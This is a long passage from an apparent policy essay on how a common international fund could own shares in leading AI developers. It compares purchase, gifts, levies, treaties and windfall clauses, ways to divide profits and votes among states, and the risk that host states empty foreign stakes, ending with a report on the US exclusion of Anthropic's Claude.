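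Buying the shares quickly would be expensive because few are for sale at any one time. Anthropic's record offering came to only about 5.4 percent of the company, so a buyer who took every share would have had little more than half of a 10 percent stake. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic had also set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors. The price of a 10 percent stake rose from $150 billion to about $200 billion between the offer and the first trade.

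When a fund buys new shares at an offering, the money goes to the developer, which will probably spend much of it on computing power. A fund that bought the shares to slow a race would therefore be helping to pay for that race. If it bought from existing shareholders instead, its money would not go directly to the developer.

Buying shares at the market price also transfers no wealth. Members pay $300 billion for shares worth $300 billion, and they come out ahead only if AI proves more valuable than investors expected. The shares may be worth having as insurance, but a country too poor to buy in gets nothing. Fortune notes that even if the US government owned shares in AI companies, the companies would not necessarily be paying for the disruption they cause. If the government bought the shares, taxpayers would be paying the companies' owners.

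### Shares as a gift

The American debate of 2026 began with proposals for gifts. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the fund would invest in AI companies and in the wider economy. On its page for the paper, OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper calls for solutions that are "ultimately" global, but the fund it describes is national.

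On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies that could be involved. PYMNTS, citing reports by CNBC and NOTUS, wrote that Trump had been discussing a stake with OpenAI for more than a year and that his officials had talked to several other developers about giving up shares voluntarily.

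In July, the Irish Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake, and described the talks as early (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading AI company to give the same proportion, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). At the valuations in the table above, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, and 5 percent of all three companies almost $190 billion.

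Altman's condition makes sense for a donor. If a company issues new shares to a fund until the fund owns 5 percent, each existing shareholder's claim shrinks by 5 percent. A company that does this alone becomes slightly less attractive to investors than its rivals, a disadvantage that disappears if they all do it. But any company can decline. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was "sitting it out", although Anthropic had suggested a sovereign wealth fund for AI as a policy.

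Companies may also expect something in return for their gift. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If so, the gift creates the conflict of interest that makes public stakes a danger to safety rules. An international fund would then probably attract smaller gifts, because Washington can protect an American developer from regulation or foreign rivals in ways that a group of foreign governments cannot. The group's best offer might be access to its members' markets, which would be worth a good deal only if the members included large economies.

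### A levy paid in shares

U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require each large AI company to issue enough new shares for the government to own half the company. The new shares would come in the same classes as the existing ones, so the government would get half the votes as well as half the profits.

Suppose a developer has a billion shares worth $1,000 each. Under the bill, it would issue another billion to the government. The company would still be worth $1 trillion, but each share would be worth $500, and the existing shareholders would have lost $500 billion. Under a levy that gave a fund only 10 percent, the developer would issue 111 million new shares. The share price would fall to $900, and the existing shareholders would lose $100 billion. In both cases the company spends no cash, and the fund doesn't have to find willing sellers.

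The bill covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or very large AI models (the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations during training). It would reach chipmakers and data-centre owners as well as developers. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from their AI work, and the levy would fall only on the AI part. A common fund might copy this rule so that it would own a share of Google's AI work rather than a share of the whole company, where half the value comes from search advertising.

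The levy also applies to shares issued later, including those that companies give their staff as pay. Otherwise a company could dilute the government's half by issuing more shares to everyone else. But this makes raising money from new investors expensive for the existing private owners. Suppose the developer in the example, now half owned by the government, raises $20 billion from new investors. It has to give the government as many shares as it sells. The company is then worth $1,020 billion, of which the government owns $510 billion, the new investors $20 billion and the earlier private owners $490 billion. The earlier owners have lost $10 billion, or 50 cents for every dollar the company raised.

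Developers that depend on outside money would grow more slowly under such a rule. People who want to slow the race might see that as an advantage, but investors and engineers could move to countries without the levy, and some of the dangerous work would go with them. Taking a percentage only once, with a guarantee that the fund's stake will shrink like everyone else's when the company issues more shares, would do less damage to investment. However, the fund's share of each developer would gradually fall.

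It is harder to see where the bill's promised income would come from. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, more than three times as much as Norway's. The government would pay out 5 percent of this each year, about $350 billion, which his office says could give every American more than $1,000. The bill would also bar any payment that required the fund to sell its shares. But many of the companies pay small dividends or none, so either the fund would have to sell shares anyway or the companies would have to start paying out money they now invest. A common fund that promised its members a fixed annual income would face the same choice.

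Sanders released the text on 18 June. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill did not yet have a number and was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses when it ends in early January 2027. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, published in October, the blogger Cameron (2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea being discussed. Neither the bill nor the talks with OpenAI appears to have produced a fund since then.

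None of these national schemes sets anything aside for other countries. OpenAI's fund would pay American citizens, Trump spoke of the American public, and the Sanders bill directs its money to people in the United States. If the United States took half of the shares in its developers, a common fund would have to either negotiate with the US government for part of that half or ask private shareholders to give up more of their holdings. An international portion would be much easier to agree on before the national levy than after it. A tenth of Sanders's half, for instance, would give other countries 5 percent of each developer.

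### An allotment under a treaty

Nobody appears to have drafted a treaty that would give shares to a common fund, so its terms are guesswork. The simplest version would commit each host state to pass a levy like Sanders's, but at a lower rate and with the shares going to the fund. In the three-developer example, a 10 percent levy would give the fund $300 billion of shares without any member having to raise the money.

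A treaty could oblige developers to hand over shares, but the states that host them could refuse to join it. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. Congress has not passed a levy for the benefit of Americans, and supporters would have to persuade American legislators to accept one that partly benefits foreigners.

The bargain would also be lopsided. Suppose developers A and B are in one state and C is in another. At 10 percent, the first state's companies give the fund shares worth $200 billion and the second's give $100 billion. If the two states split the fund equally, each has a claim worth $150 billion, so the first has given up $50 billion. If 98 other countries join and all 100 have equal claims, each claim is worth $3 billion, so the two host states have given up nearly all the value their companies contributed. They might still agree in return for something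 else, such as safety commitments or an open market for their products.

A treaty has two advantages over the other routes. If all the host states join, it can apply to every developer, so that none loses investors to a rival outside the scheme. It can also cover a state project, which has no shares to buy or tax. The government running the project could promise the fund a fixed portion of the project's earnings, although members would have to trust that government's accounts.

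### A promise triggered by very large profits

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a sliding scale for their windfall clause, based on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. Like an income tax, it applies a higher rate to each successive slice of profit. They offered the scale as an illustration and expected better versions to follow.

The following figures apply their scale to a profit of $2 trillion and assume world output of $120 trillion a year, a round number close to the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025 and 2026.

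| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | The same slice in dollars | Rate | Payment on a $2,000 billion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | First $120 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | Next $1,080 billion | 1 percent | $10.8 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | Next $10,800 billion | 20 percent | $160 billion |
| Above 10 percent | Everything above $12,000 billion | 50 percent | 0 |

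The company would owe $170.8 billion, or 8.5 percent of its profit. On a profit of $1 trillion it would owe only $8.8 billion, because none of that profit reaches the 20 percent band.

The early payments are deliberately small, so that the company and the recipient can practice before much money is at stake. They would also help show a court that the company meant to be bound. Each higher rate applies only to profits above its threshold, so a company that earns more always keeps more. The clause would count profits across the corporate group, so that a developer could not avoid payment by moving profits into a subsidiary that had not signed.

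Tying the scale to world output keeps ordinary growth from counting as a windfall, but it also reduces the payment on a given profit if AI enriches everyone at once. If world output doubled to $240 trillion, the same $2 trillion profit would fall below the 20 percent band, and the payment would drop from $170.8 billion to $17.6 billion.

These rates are also too low to slow a race much. The two-state example needed a pool of 41 percent, or 51 percent if the money went to other countries. On this scale, a company would pay 41 percent of its profit only when that profit was more than a third of world output. It would never pay 51 percent, because the top rate is 50 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the scale mainly to share wealth. A version meant to slow developers would need much higher rates, starting at much lower profits.

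Companies may be more willing to sign while a windfall still looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company directors can legally do so, despite their duty to the company, because the low chance of a windfall means the promise costs little when they make it, and it brings goodwill from staff, customers and governments. That argument was easier to make in 2020, when no firm had ever reached the 20 percent band and only the oil company Saudi Aramco was in the 1 percent band. Investors who now value a developer at $1.5 trillion presumably see some chance of enormous profits, so its directors would find it harder to argue that promising away part of them costs little.

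A company might also go back on its promise before it falls due. OpenAI once limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues mention this cap as a possible model for a windfall clause. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, as investors' expectations rose. A windfall clause would need a counterparty with the right and the money to sue, and a common fund might fill that role better than a charity the developer had founded.

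### Would investors avoid companies that sign?

Investors have a reason to prefer a developer that has not signed the clause. Its shareholders keep all the gains from its best outcomes, so it can offer new investors a higher return. If careful companies sign and careless ones don't, the clause could help the careless ones outcompete the careful ones.

The size of the problem depends on how much the company promises. In the three-developer example, each company's chance of the prize is worth $600 billion. A promise to give away 10 percent of the prize therefore has an expected cost of $60 billion and lowers the company's value from $1,000 billion to $940 billion. To raise $20 billion, the company would have to sell about 2.1 percent of itself instead of 2 percent, which is a minor disadvantage. A promise to give away half the prize would lower the company's value to $700 billion, and it would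 have to sell about 2.9 percent. A promise large enough to slow the race would therefore put a developer at a real disadvantage unless its rivals were bound too.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that companies could pay in shares instead of cash. In one version, the developer would issue a set number of shares to the recipient once the developer's profits or market value passed a threshold. Meanwhile, it could sell new investors preferred shares, which have a claim on profits ahead of anything given away under the clause.

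Paying in shares keeps cash inside the company when it might want to invest, but it is a weak reply to the central objection. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and a company that owes $1 billion of shares can use cash to buy back the same amount from other holders. Either way, the existing owners are $1 billion poorer. A first claim on profits matters most to investors when a company is struggling, whereas the clause takes effect only when profits are vast.

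If the clause applied only to the shares that existed when the company signed, new investors would be fully protected, but the company could escape its promise. A start-up with 100 shares might promise half the profits belonging to those shares, then issue another 300 to investors and staff over the next few years. The promise would then cover an eighth of the company's profits, and the company could shrink that share further by issuing more stock and using the money to buy back the original shares. Any clause that costs new investors nothing is likely to have this defect, because a company can always replace old capital with new.

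### Buying only the prize

The same paper suggests using contingent convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares if a stated event occurs, in this case the company's profits reaching the windfall level. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined developers giving these bonds to a charity, but a common fund could also buy them rather than rely on donations.

Buying a claim on the prize alone could be cheaper than buying ordinary shares. A tenth of the three developers costs $300 billion, but $120 billion of that pays for their ordinary business, which has little to do with the race. At a fair price, a claim on a tenth of the prize would cost $60 billion from each developer, or $180 billion in all. The fund would then receive $180 billion whichever developer won.

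Developers might not sell at that price. If each of the three believed it had a one in two chance of winning, each would want $90 billion, and the fund would have to pay $270 billion for claims that could return at most $180 billion. The fund would do better to buy from outside investors, who have less reason to overestimate any one developer's chances, although they could sell only claims on shares they already held. Buying from them would also avoid giving the fund's money to the developers.

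## How to divide profits and votes among states

Once a fund owns shares in developers, its members have to agree on who receives the earnings and who decides how the fund votes. They can use different formulas for the two, since a government might accept fewer votes in return for a larger share of the earnings, or the reverse. Members vote inside the fund, and the fund then votes as one shareholder among many in each developer. If the fund's shares carry few votes, its members will have little influence over the developer however they divide the votes inside the fund.

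Nobody appears to have published a formula for dividing the profits and votes of a common fund of this kind among states. The two most detailed proposals for something similar differ on what states should own. Bostrom would let governments and private investors buy shares directly in AI companies. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, would have governments jointly own a single developer. Both write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

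### Shares that anyone can buy

Under Bostrom's model, open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI under the host government's rules, and individuals, sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments can all buy their shares. He regards the present arrangement as a rough version of this. It has moved closer to the model since he wrote, now that SpaceX and Anthropic have sold shares to the public.

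In the many-company version, developers keep competing, and investors can reduce the risk of backing the wrong one by buying shares in all of them, as a common fund would. In the one-company version, the host government picks a single firm and helps it gain a large lead through subsidies or rules that hold competitors back. The firm might also buy its rivals. A large lead would give it time to slow down and test safeguards at a dangerous stage. Bostrom does not choose between the versions, but the choice matters to foreign shareholders because, with only one company, they cannot diversify across developers and a single host state has power over their entire stake.

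In his example, a company could separate votes from profits by issuing three classes of share. All carry a right to profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy class A. The company could reserve the other two for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allot class C to founders and other key parties. The United States might also offer class C shares to countries that help it restrict exports of advanced chips. This would let anyone share in the profits while using the extra votes to reward policies the host state wanted.

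Bostrom doesn't say how many shares of each class there would be, and the division of votes depends heavily on those numbers. If 90 percent of the shares were class A, 9 percent class B and 1 percent class C, the class C shares would carry 85 percent of the votes. A common fund that owned a tenth of the company, all in class A, would have less than 1 percent of the votes. At the extreme, a government could hold a single "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions, which Bostrom regards as a form of soft nationalisation.

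Bostrom suggests, as an example, that any one foreign country, counting its government and citizens together, might own up to about 20 percent. In the race between two states described earlier, if each state owned 20 percent of the other's developer, the effect would be the same as pooling 40 percent of the prize and splitting it equally. That is just below the 41 percent at which caution became the better choice. Real holdings are far smaller, and a 20 percent stake in Anthropic would have cost $300 billion at the offer price. Bostrom concedes that the share of profits and votes his model offers America's rivals is, at present, "certainly not enough" to make them abandon their own programmes, but he thinks it might make those programmes a little smaller or less urgent.

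Poor states receive only what they can afford to buy. Bostrom acknowledges that people in low-income countries would each have very little influence, but replies that a US government project or a privately held company would give them even less. Charities or a body under the United Nations could buy shares on their behalf. The host state would gain twice, since a company pays most of its tax where it is incorporated. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, a fund with a tenth of the shares has a claim on only 7.9 percent of pre-tax profits. Bostrom counts the host state's tax advantage as a reason for other countries to prefer a jointly owned organisation.

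### Whether open shareholding is more equal than nationalisation

Bostrom defends the fairness of his model with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for the world's wealth is about 0.89. Share ownership is more concentrated, and he guesses that its coefficient is 0.90 to 0.92. He calculates 0.96 for a project nationalised by the US government, even if every American had an equal stake in it. By this measure, nationalisation looks more unequal than open shareholding.

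The 0.96 figure depends only on population. When a fraction p of humanity shares something equally and everyone else has none of it, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p, and Americans are 4.2 percent of humanity. By the same rule, a project nationalised by China would score about 0.83, because roughly 17 percent of the world's people live there. That score is much more equal than the one for open shareholding, but few people outside China would find the arrangement fairer, so the measure does not capture the openness to foreigners that Bostrom values in his model.

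The figure for shareholding is the weaker of the two. Bostrom's evidence is that the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares but only about 35 percent of all wealth. A difference that large could well add more than 0.01 to 0.03 to the Gini coefficient, especially as many people own no shares. If a fraction p of people own shares and the coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − p(1 − g). If a fifth of humanity owns shares, including through pensions, and g is 0.8, the world coefficient is 0.96, the same as for the nationalised project. With the same g, 45 percent of humanity would have to own shares for the coefficient to fall to 0.91. These inputs are guesses too, but plausible enough to put Bostrom's ranking in doubt.

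He applies the comparison to influence as well as money. If founders held shares with 1,000 votes each, influence would be much more concentrated than profits. But he points out that an equal stake for every American is a generous assumption about a government project. Foreign governments would also tax some of their residents' gains from open shareholding and spend the money on public services.

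For the designer of a fund, the size of an equal payout matters more here than who owns the rest of the profits. If a tenth of the profits went equally to everyone on earth, either coefficient would fall by a tenth, from 0.91 to 0.82 under open shareholding and from 0.96 to 0.86 under the nationalised project. A nationalised project that gave away a tenth would therefore be more equal than open shareholding that gave away nothing.

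### Objections to open shareholding

When Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, one reader objected that it would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors whose work had made the world more dangerous. The same reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, for fear of adding to the danger. The valuation has since risen about 1,500-fold, though later share issues would have diluted an early stake. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, for example by an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion. Almost nobody would pay a tax with that threshold, so a fund would need something closer to the levies discussed earlier to collect a substantial share of the founders' windfall.

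Another reader thought the model effectively let companies do as they liked. Bostrom replied that it contains two vetoes, since a company can decline to build a system it considers too risky and the host government can forbid one. A government running its own project has only one veto. This is a fair point if there is only one company. With several, the company's veto is much weaker because a competitor can build whatever a cautious firm turns down, as Bostrom acknowledges in the paper.

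A third complaint was that the people who run a company can use it for their own ends even when many others own the shares, for instance by making its AI favour their politics or interests. Bostrom replied that government officials abuse their positions too, and that critics would have to show that companies are worse. That reply may satisfy someone choosing between a company and a ministry, but it is less useful to a foreign government holding class A shares, which would have no way to stop abuse by either.

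### How Intelsat divided ownership

MacAskill's alternative draws on the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which built and owned a worldwide satellite network. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, represented the United States and managed the network.

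The other members had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if those three sided with Washington. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

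The United States obtained these terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent arrangements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40 percent and required Comsat to hand over the management by 1979. The treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), matched each investor's share of the organisation to its percentage of all use, with a minimum share even for an investor that used nothing. Investors supplied capital in return for repayment and compensation. A separate assembly gave every state one vote and required a two-thirds majority of those voting on matters of substance, but on general policy it could mostly only make recommendations.

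As other countries used the satellites more, the American share shrank. By 1996 it was 19 percent of an organisation with 139 members, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations*, 1996). Each country named one investor to take part on its behalf. Shares could also rise again. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* describes an increase of about two percentage points for the coming year, based on usage and investment. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 (GAO 2004). By then it faced competition from undersea cables and other satellites, and the Cold War motive for it had gone.

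A common fund could copy the rule by basing shares on how much each country spends on AI services. Poor countries would begin with tiny shares that grew as they adopted the technology, with no need to renegotiate the treaty. But the rule would reward governments for steering their public services towards the fund's own developers. Intelsat had a similar problem. GAO noted that many of Intelsat's owners also controlled access to their national markets, which gave them a financial reason to keep competitors out.

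States negotiated the satellite agreement from scratch in about two years, partly because few countries took part, which suggests that states can agree quickly. The history gives less reason to expect a leading state to accept losing control for long. American negotiators expected their technical lead to shrink, so they traded later influence for control at the start. Forethought points out that a country whose lead in AI was growing might refuse that trade. AGI would also have more military value than communications satellites, which makes it harder to share.

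### A developer that governments own together

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's design for such a project and a plain-English draft of its treaty. He presents it as work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. China could join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and its members would stop training the most advanced models anywhere else.

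Only countries can vote, and their votes are based on their equity. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the equity set aside for non-members apparently carries no such influence. The balance of votes therefore depends on who buys the 23 percent of equity left for later investors.

| Holder | Equity | Votes if states buy the last 23 percent | Votes if private investors buy it |
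|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | 58 percent | 78 percent |
| Eight other founders | 15 percent | 17 percent | 22 percent |
| Non-members in good standing | 10 percent | None | None |
| Later investors | 23 percent | 26 percent | None |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone in either case. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty includes only the vote requirement. Under that wording, the United States could also make major decisions alone until other states had bought more than 11 of the 23 percentage points. The founders' consent is therefore the main limit on American power, and a treaty would have to include it explicitly.

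Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. The eight smaller founders would together owe $150 billion for a run of that size.

The tenth for non-members is a payment for restraint. To be in good standing, a country must not have attacked members or trained a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's permission. That limit is a hundred times the threshold in Sanders's bill, and the project could change it. In return, the country receives part of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would shut non-members that are not in good standing out of all AI-related trade.

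Half of the tenth would go equally to each country, and half would follow population. Suppose the project made $1 trillion a year and 190 countries were in good standing. Each would receive about $263 million plus roughly $6 for every inhabitant. A country of 20 million people would get $385 million, or $19 a person, which is worth having where average income is a few hundred dollars a year. An island state of 100,000 would get more than $2,600 a person. China would get less than $9 billion, under 1 percent of the profits. The payment might help persuade countries that could not have built AGI anyway to comply, but it would do little to restrain China, the country most able to compete. Restraining China would depend mainly on the threat to its trade and the chance to buy a larger stake.

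One reader called the plan a permanent dictatorship by a few English-speaking countries and asked why China, Europe or anyone else would accept it. The reader's arithmetic was slightly off, since the five English-speaking founders reach 67 percent of the equity only together with the other four, but the complaint still has force. MacAskill agrees that the membership is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any real control, since the likely alternative is an American project in which they have no votes. The treaty would also be temporary, with new arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members did renegotiate as promised, although they took four years to agree the new terms and bring them into force, but a United States that already had AGI would have much less to gain from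 another bargain.

Another reader recalled the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed after a nuclear race had begun. MacAskill bases his case for American participation on shared costs and the allies' leverage over chip production. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He considers many such threats unlikely today but thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. He also worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power. He has grown more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

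### A developer owned by middle powers

Countries outside the United States and China could also set up a joint AI developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that are too small to keep up alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The partners would pool computers, researchers and data, and share the resulting models.

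Under the blueprint, benefits would largely follow contributions, as at the European physics laboratory CERN. A member could supply money, computing power, data or staff and receive access and licensing rights in proportion, though all members might share the rights to some models. The blueprint leaves the voting formula to the founders, who would also have to agree on the cash value of contributions such as datasets and research teams. Countries with little to contribute might join as research partners, but the blueprint reserves no profits for them.

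The project appears to cost much less than a common fund. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading computer cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion, whereas a tenth share of today's three specialist developers costs at least $375 billion. Their projections may be much too low. They note that the head of Anthropic expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while their own trend gives $1.15 billion for that year. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about four times the projected cost of the 2028 cluster. A developer that finishes well behind the leaders may also earn very little.

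A new developer would also be another competitor, which makes the race in Gan's model more dangerous. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the developer they propose would be more responsible than the existing companies and would push those companies to improve, because they would all compete for the same researchers. Gan's model cannot be used to test this argument, because it holds each developer's safety share fixed. The strongest reason to build such a developer is independence, since dividends cannot guarantee a country access to advanced AI if Washington or Beijing decides to cut it off.

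### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two leading powers share the technology itself. They reject disarmament because AI has too many valuable civilian uses for either side to give it up. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the leader could in principle remove the other side's fear of defeat by handing over its best system. But neither side could be sure the other was not holding back a better one.

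One proposal is to merge a leading AI company from the United States with one from China, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the new laboratory enough money and talent to stay ahead of everyone else. It would produce one basic model, which each country would adapt to its own politics and values. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a state that can run only a few copies.

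The equal split of computing power deals directly with the military advantage that a fund cannot divide, but it is also the part of the proposal that would require the largest concession from the United States. If it applied to all AI computing power, and the American and Chinese shares were the 75 and 15 percent that Abecassis and colleagues report, each country would end up with 45 percent. The United States would have to give up the use of two-fifths of its computing power, or wait while China built enough to match it.

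The joint laboratory reassures both governments only while it has the best model, and either government could secretly use what its researchers learned there to build a better one elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib rely on the laboratory's superior resources to prevent this, but without inspections neither government could know whether that had worked. Their proposal also gives other countries no shares, votes or guaranteed access. Those countries would probably have to negotiate a stake before the merger, because two powers that had stopped competing with each other would have little reason to offer one afterwards.

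### Choosing a formula

Suppose a common fund with $300 billion of shares pays out $10 billion a year. The United States supplied $60 billion of the $300 billion, Norway $30 billion, Ethiopia nothing, and other members the rest. The population and output figures below are approximate.

| State | Payout by population | Payout by economic output | Payout by money invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $420 million | $2,600 million | $2,000 million |
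| Norway | $7 million | $40 million | $1,000 million |
| Ethiopia | $160 million | $10 million | Nothing |

The right formula depends on how the fund got its shares. If members bought them, dividing profits by population would give Norway $7 million a year on an investment of $30 billion, and it would not join. Profits from purchased shares therefore have to be divided mostly by investment, perhaps with a fixed portion for all members. If a fifth were divided by population and the rest by investment, Norway would receive about $801 million and Ethiopia $32 million.

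Most members would have paid nothing for shares that came from gifts, a levy or a treaty, so the fund can't divide them by what each member invested. Dividing them by output would send most of the money to countries that are already rich. Population is a better basis, especially for anyone who accepts Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument that people are owed a material benefit whether or not they contributed. This fund would pay only about $1.20 a person each year, which wouldn't make much difference to living standards unless the fund were far larger or AI far more profitable.

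Votes need separate treatment because a state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The International Monetary Fund allots votes by financial contribution and requires 50, 70 or 85 percent of them, depending on the decision (*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, 2025). If the common fund allotted votes by investment, the United States would have 20 percent and Norway 10 percent. Under an 85 percent rule, the United States could block any decision alone but Norway could not, while under a simple majority neither could. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) addresses this problem by choosing the threshold that brings each member's power as close as possible to its intended weight.

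The same paper notes that voting weights are difficult to change, and that those at the IMF still differ substantially from what its economic formula would give. If AI is expected to reshape the world economy, a fund would do better to follow Intelsat and regularly recalculate its weights by a rule that members accept at the start. Ethiopia would still have no votes if the weights depended on investment alone. A short list of decisions, such as changing the payout formula or selling the fund's shares, could also require the agreement of most member states, which would give countries like Ethiopia a say in them.

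## How to keep foreign shares honoured

A host state has the most reason to ignore a foreign share in an AI developer when that share is worth the most. The host gains little by cheating the fund's members if AI disappoints, but if AI transforms the economy, their stake could be worth more to the host than its reputation. The host may by then also be strong enough to disregard complaints.

In the three-developer example, a stake of a tenth in each company is worth $300 billion if the prize is $1,800 billion, and $1,920 billion if the prize is ten times as large. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, one host state controls all three companies, and breaking its promise would cost it $500 billion in lost investment, lawsuits and retaliation. The state would honour the shares if the prize were small and take them if it were large. Members who thought their stake was worth $1,110 billion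 on average could expect only $150 billion. The fund would also do less to slow a race, because the pool would vanish when the prize was large, which is when states would most want to win.

### Emptying a share without seizing it

A host state can take most of a share's value while leaving the shareholder's name on the register. Bostrom calls this de facto expropriation and notes that the US government already has many of the powers to do it. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company put government orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices. A government committee that reviews foreign investment can cap foreign ownership or restrict foreigners' votes and access to information.

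The following figures assume that a fund owns a tenth of a developer that makes a pre-tax profit of $100 billion a year, pays 21 percent tax and distributes the rest.

| What the host state does | Fund's yearly income | Which other shareholders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.9 billion | None |
| Adds a 50 percent tax on profits | $2.9 billion | All |
| Adds a 30 percent tax on dividends paid abroad | $5.5 billion | Foreign ones |
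| Bans exports, which halves profits | $4.0 billion | All |
| Makes the company double its shares and give the new ones to the state | $4.0 billion | All |
| Excludes the company from government work, which cuts profits by a tenth | $7.1 billion | All |
| Makes foreigners sell to domestic buyers | Nothing after the sale | Foreign ones |

A forced sale can harm the fund even though the fund is paid for its shares. If the host orders the sale shortly before a breakthrough, the fund loses the gain it was set up to share. Buyers who know that the fund must sell will also offer less.

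Measures aimed only at foreigners are politically easier, and Congress has come close to enacting one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors, including governments, from countries whose taxes it classed as unfair. Congress dropped the provision after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax.

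Bostrom expects AI developers to be more exposed than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by lobbying and by placing factories in politically important districts. A developer may employ few people for its size, earn enormous profits and be blamed for unemployment elsewhere.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the United States used regulatory exclusion against one of its own leading developers. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded on 24 February that the company accept "all lawful uses", that Anthropic refused two days later, and that on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. His department then ordered Claude's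 removal within 180 days.

He relied on a 2018 law that lets an agency refuse a supplier's technology and stop contractors from using it in the agency's work. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). The majority reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the department could not be sure it would work as needed in a military operation. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, because the department had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term, not its support for regulating AI.

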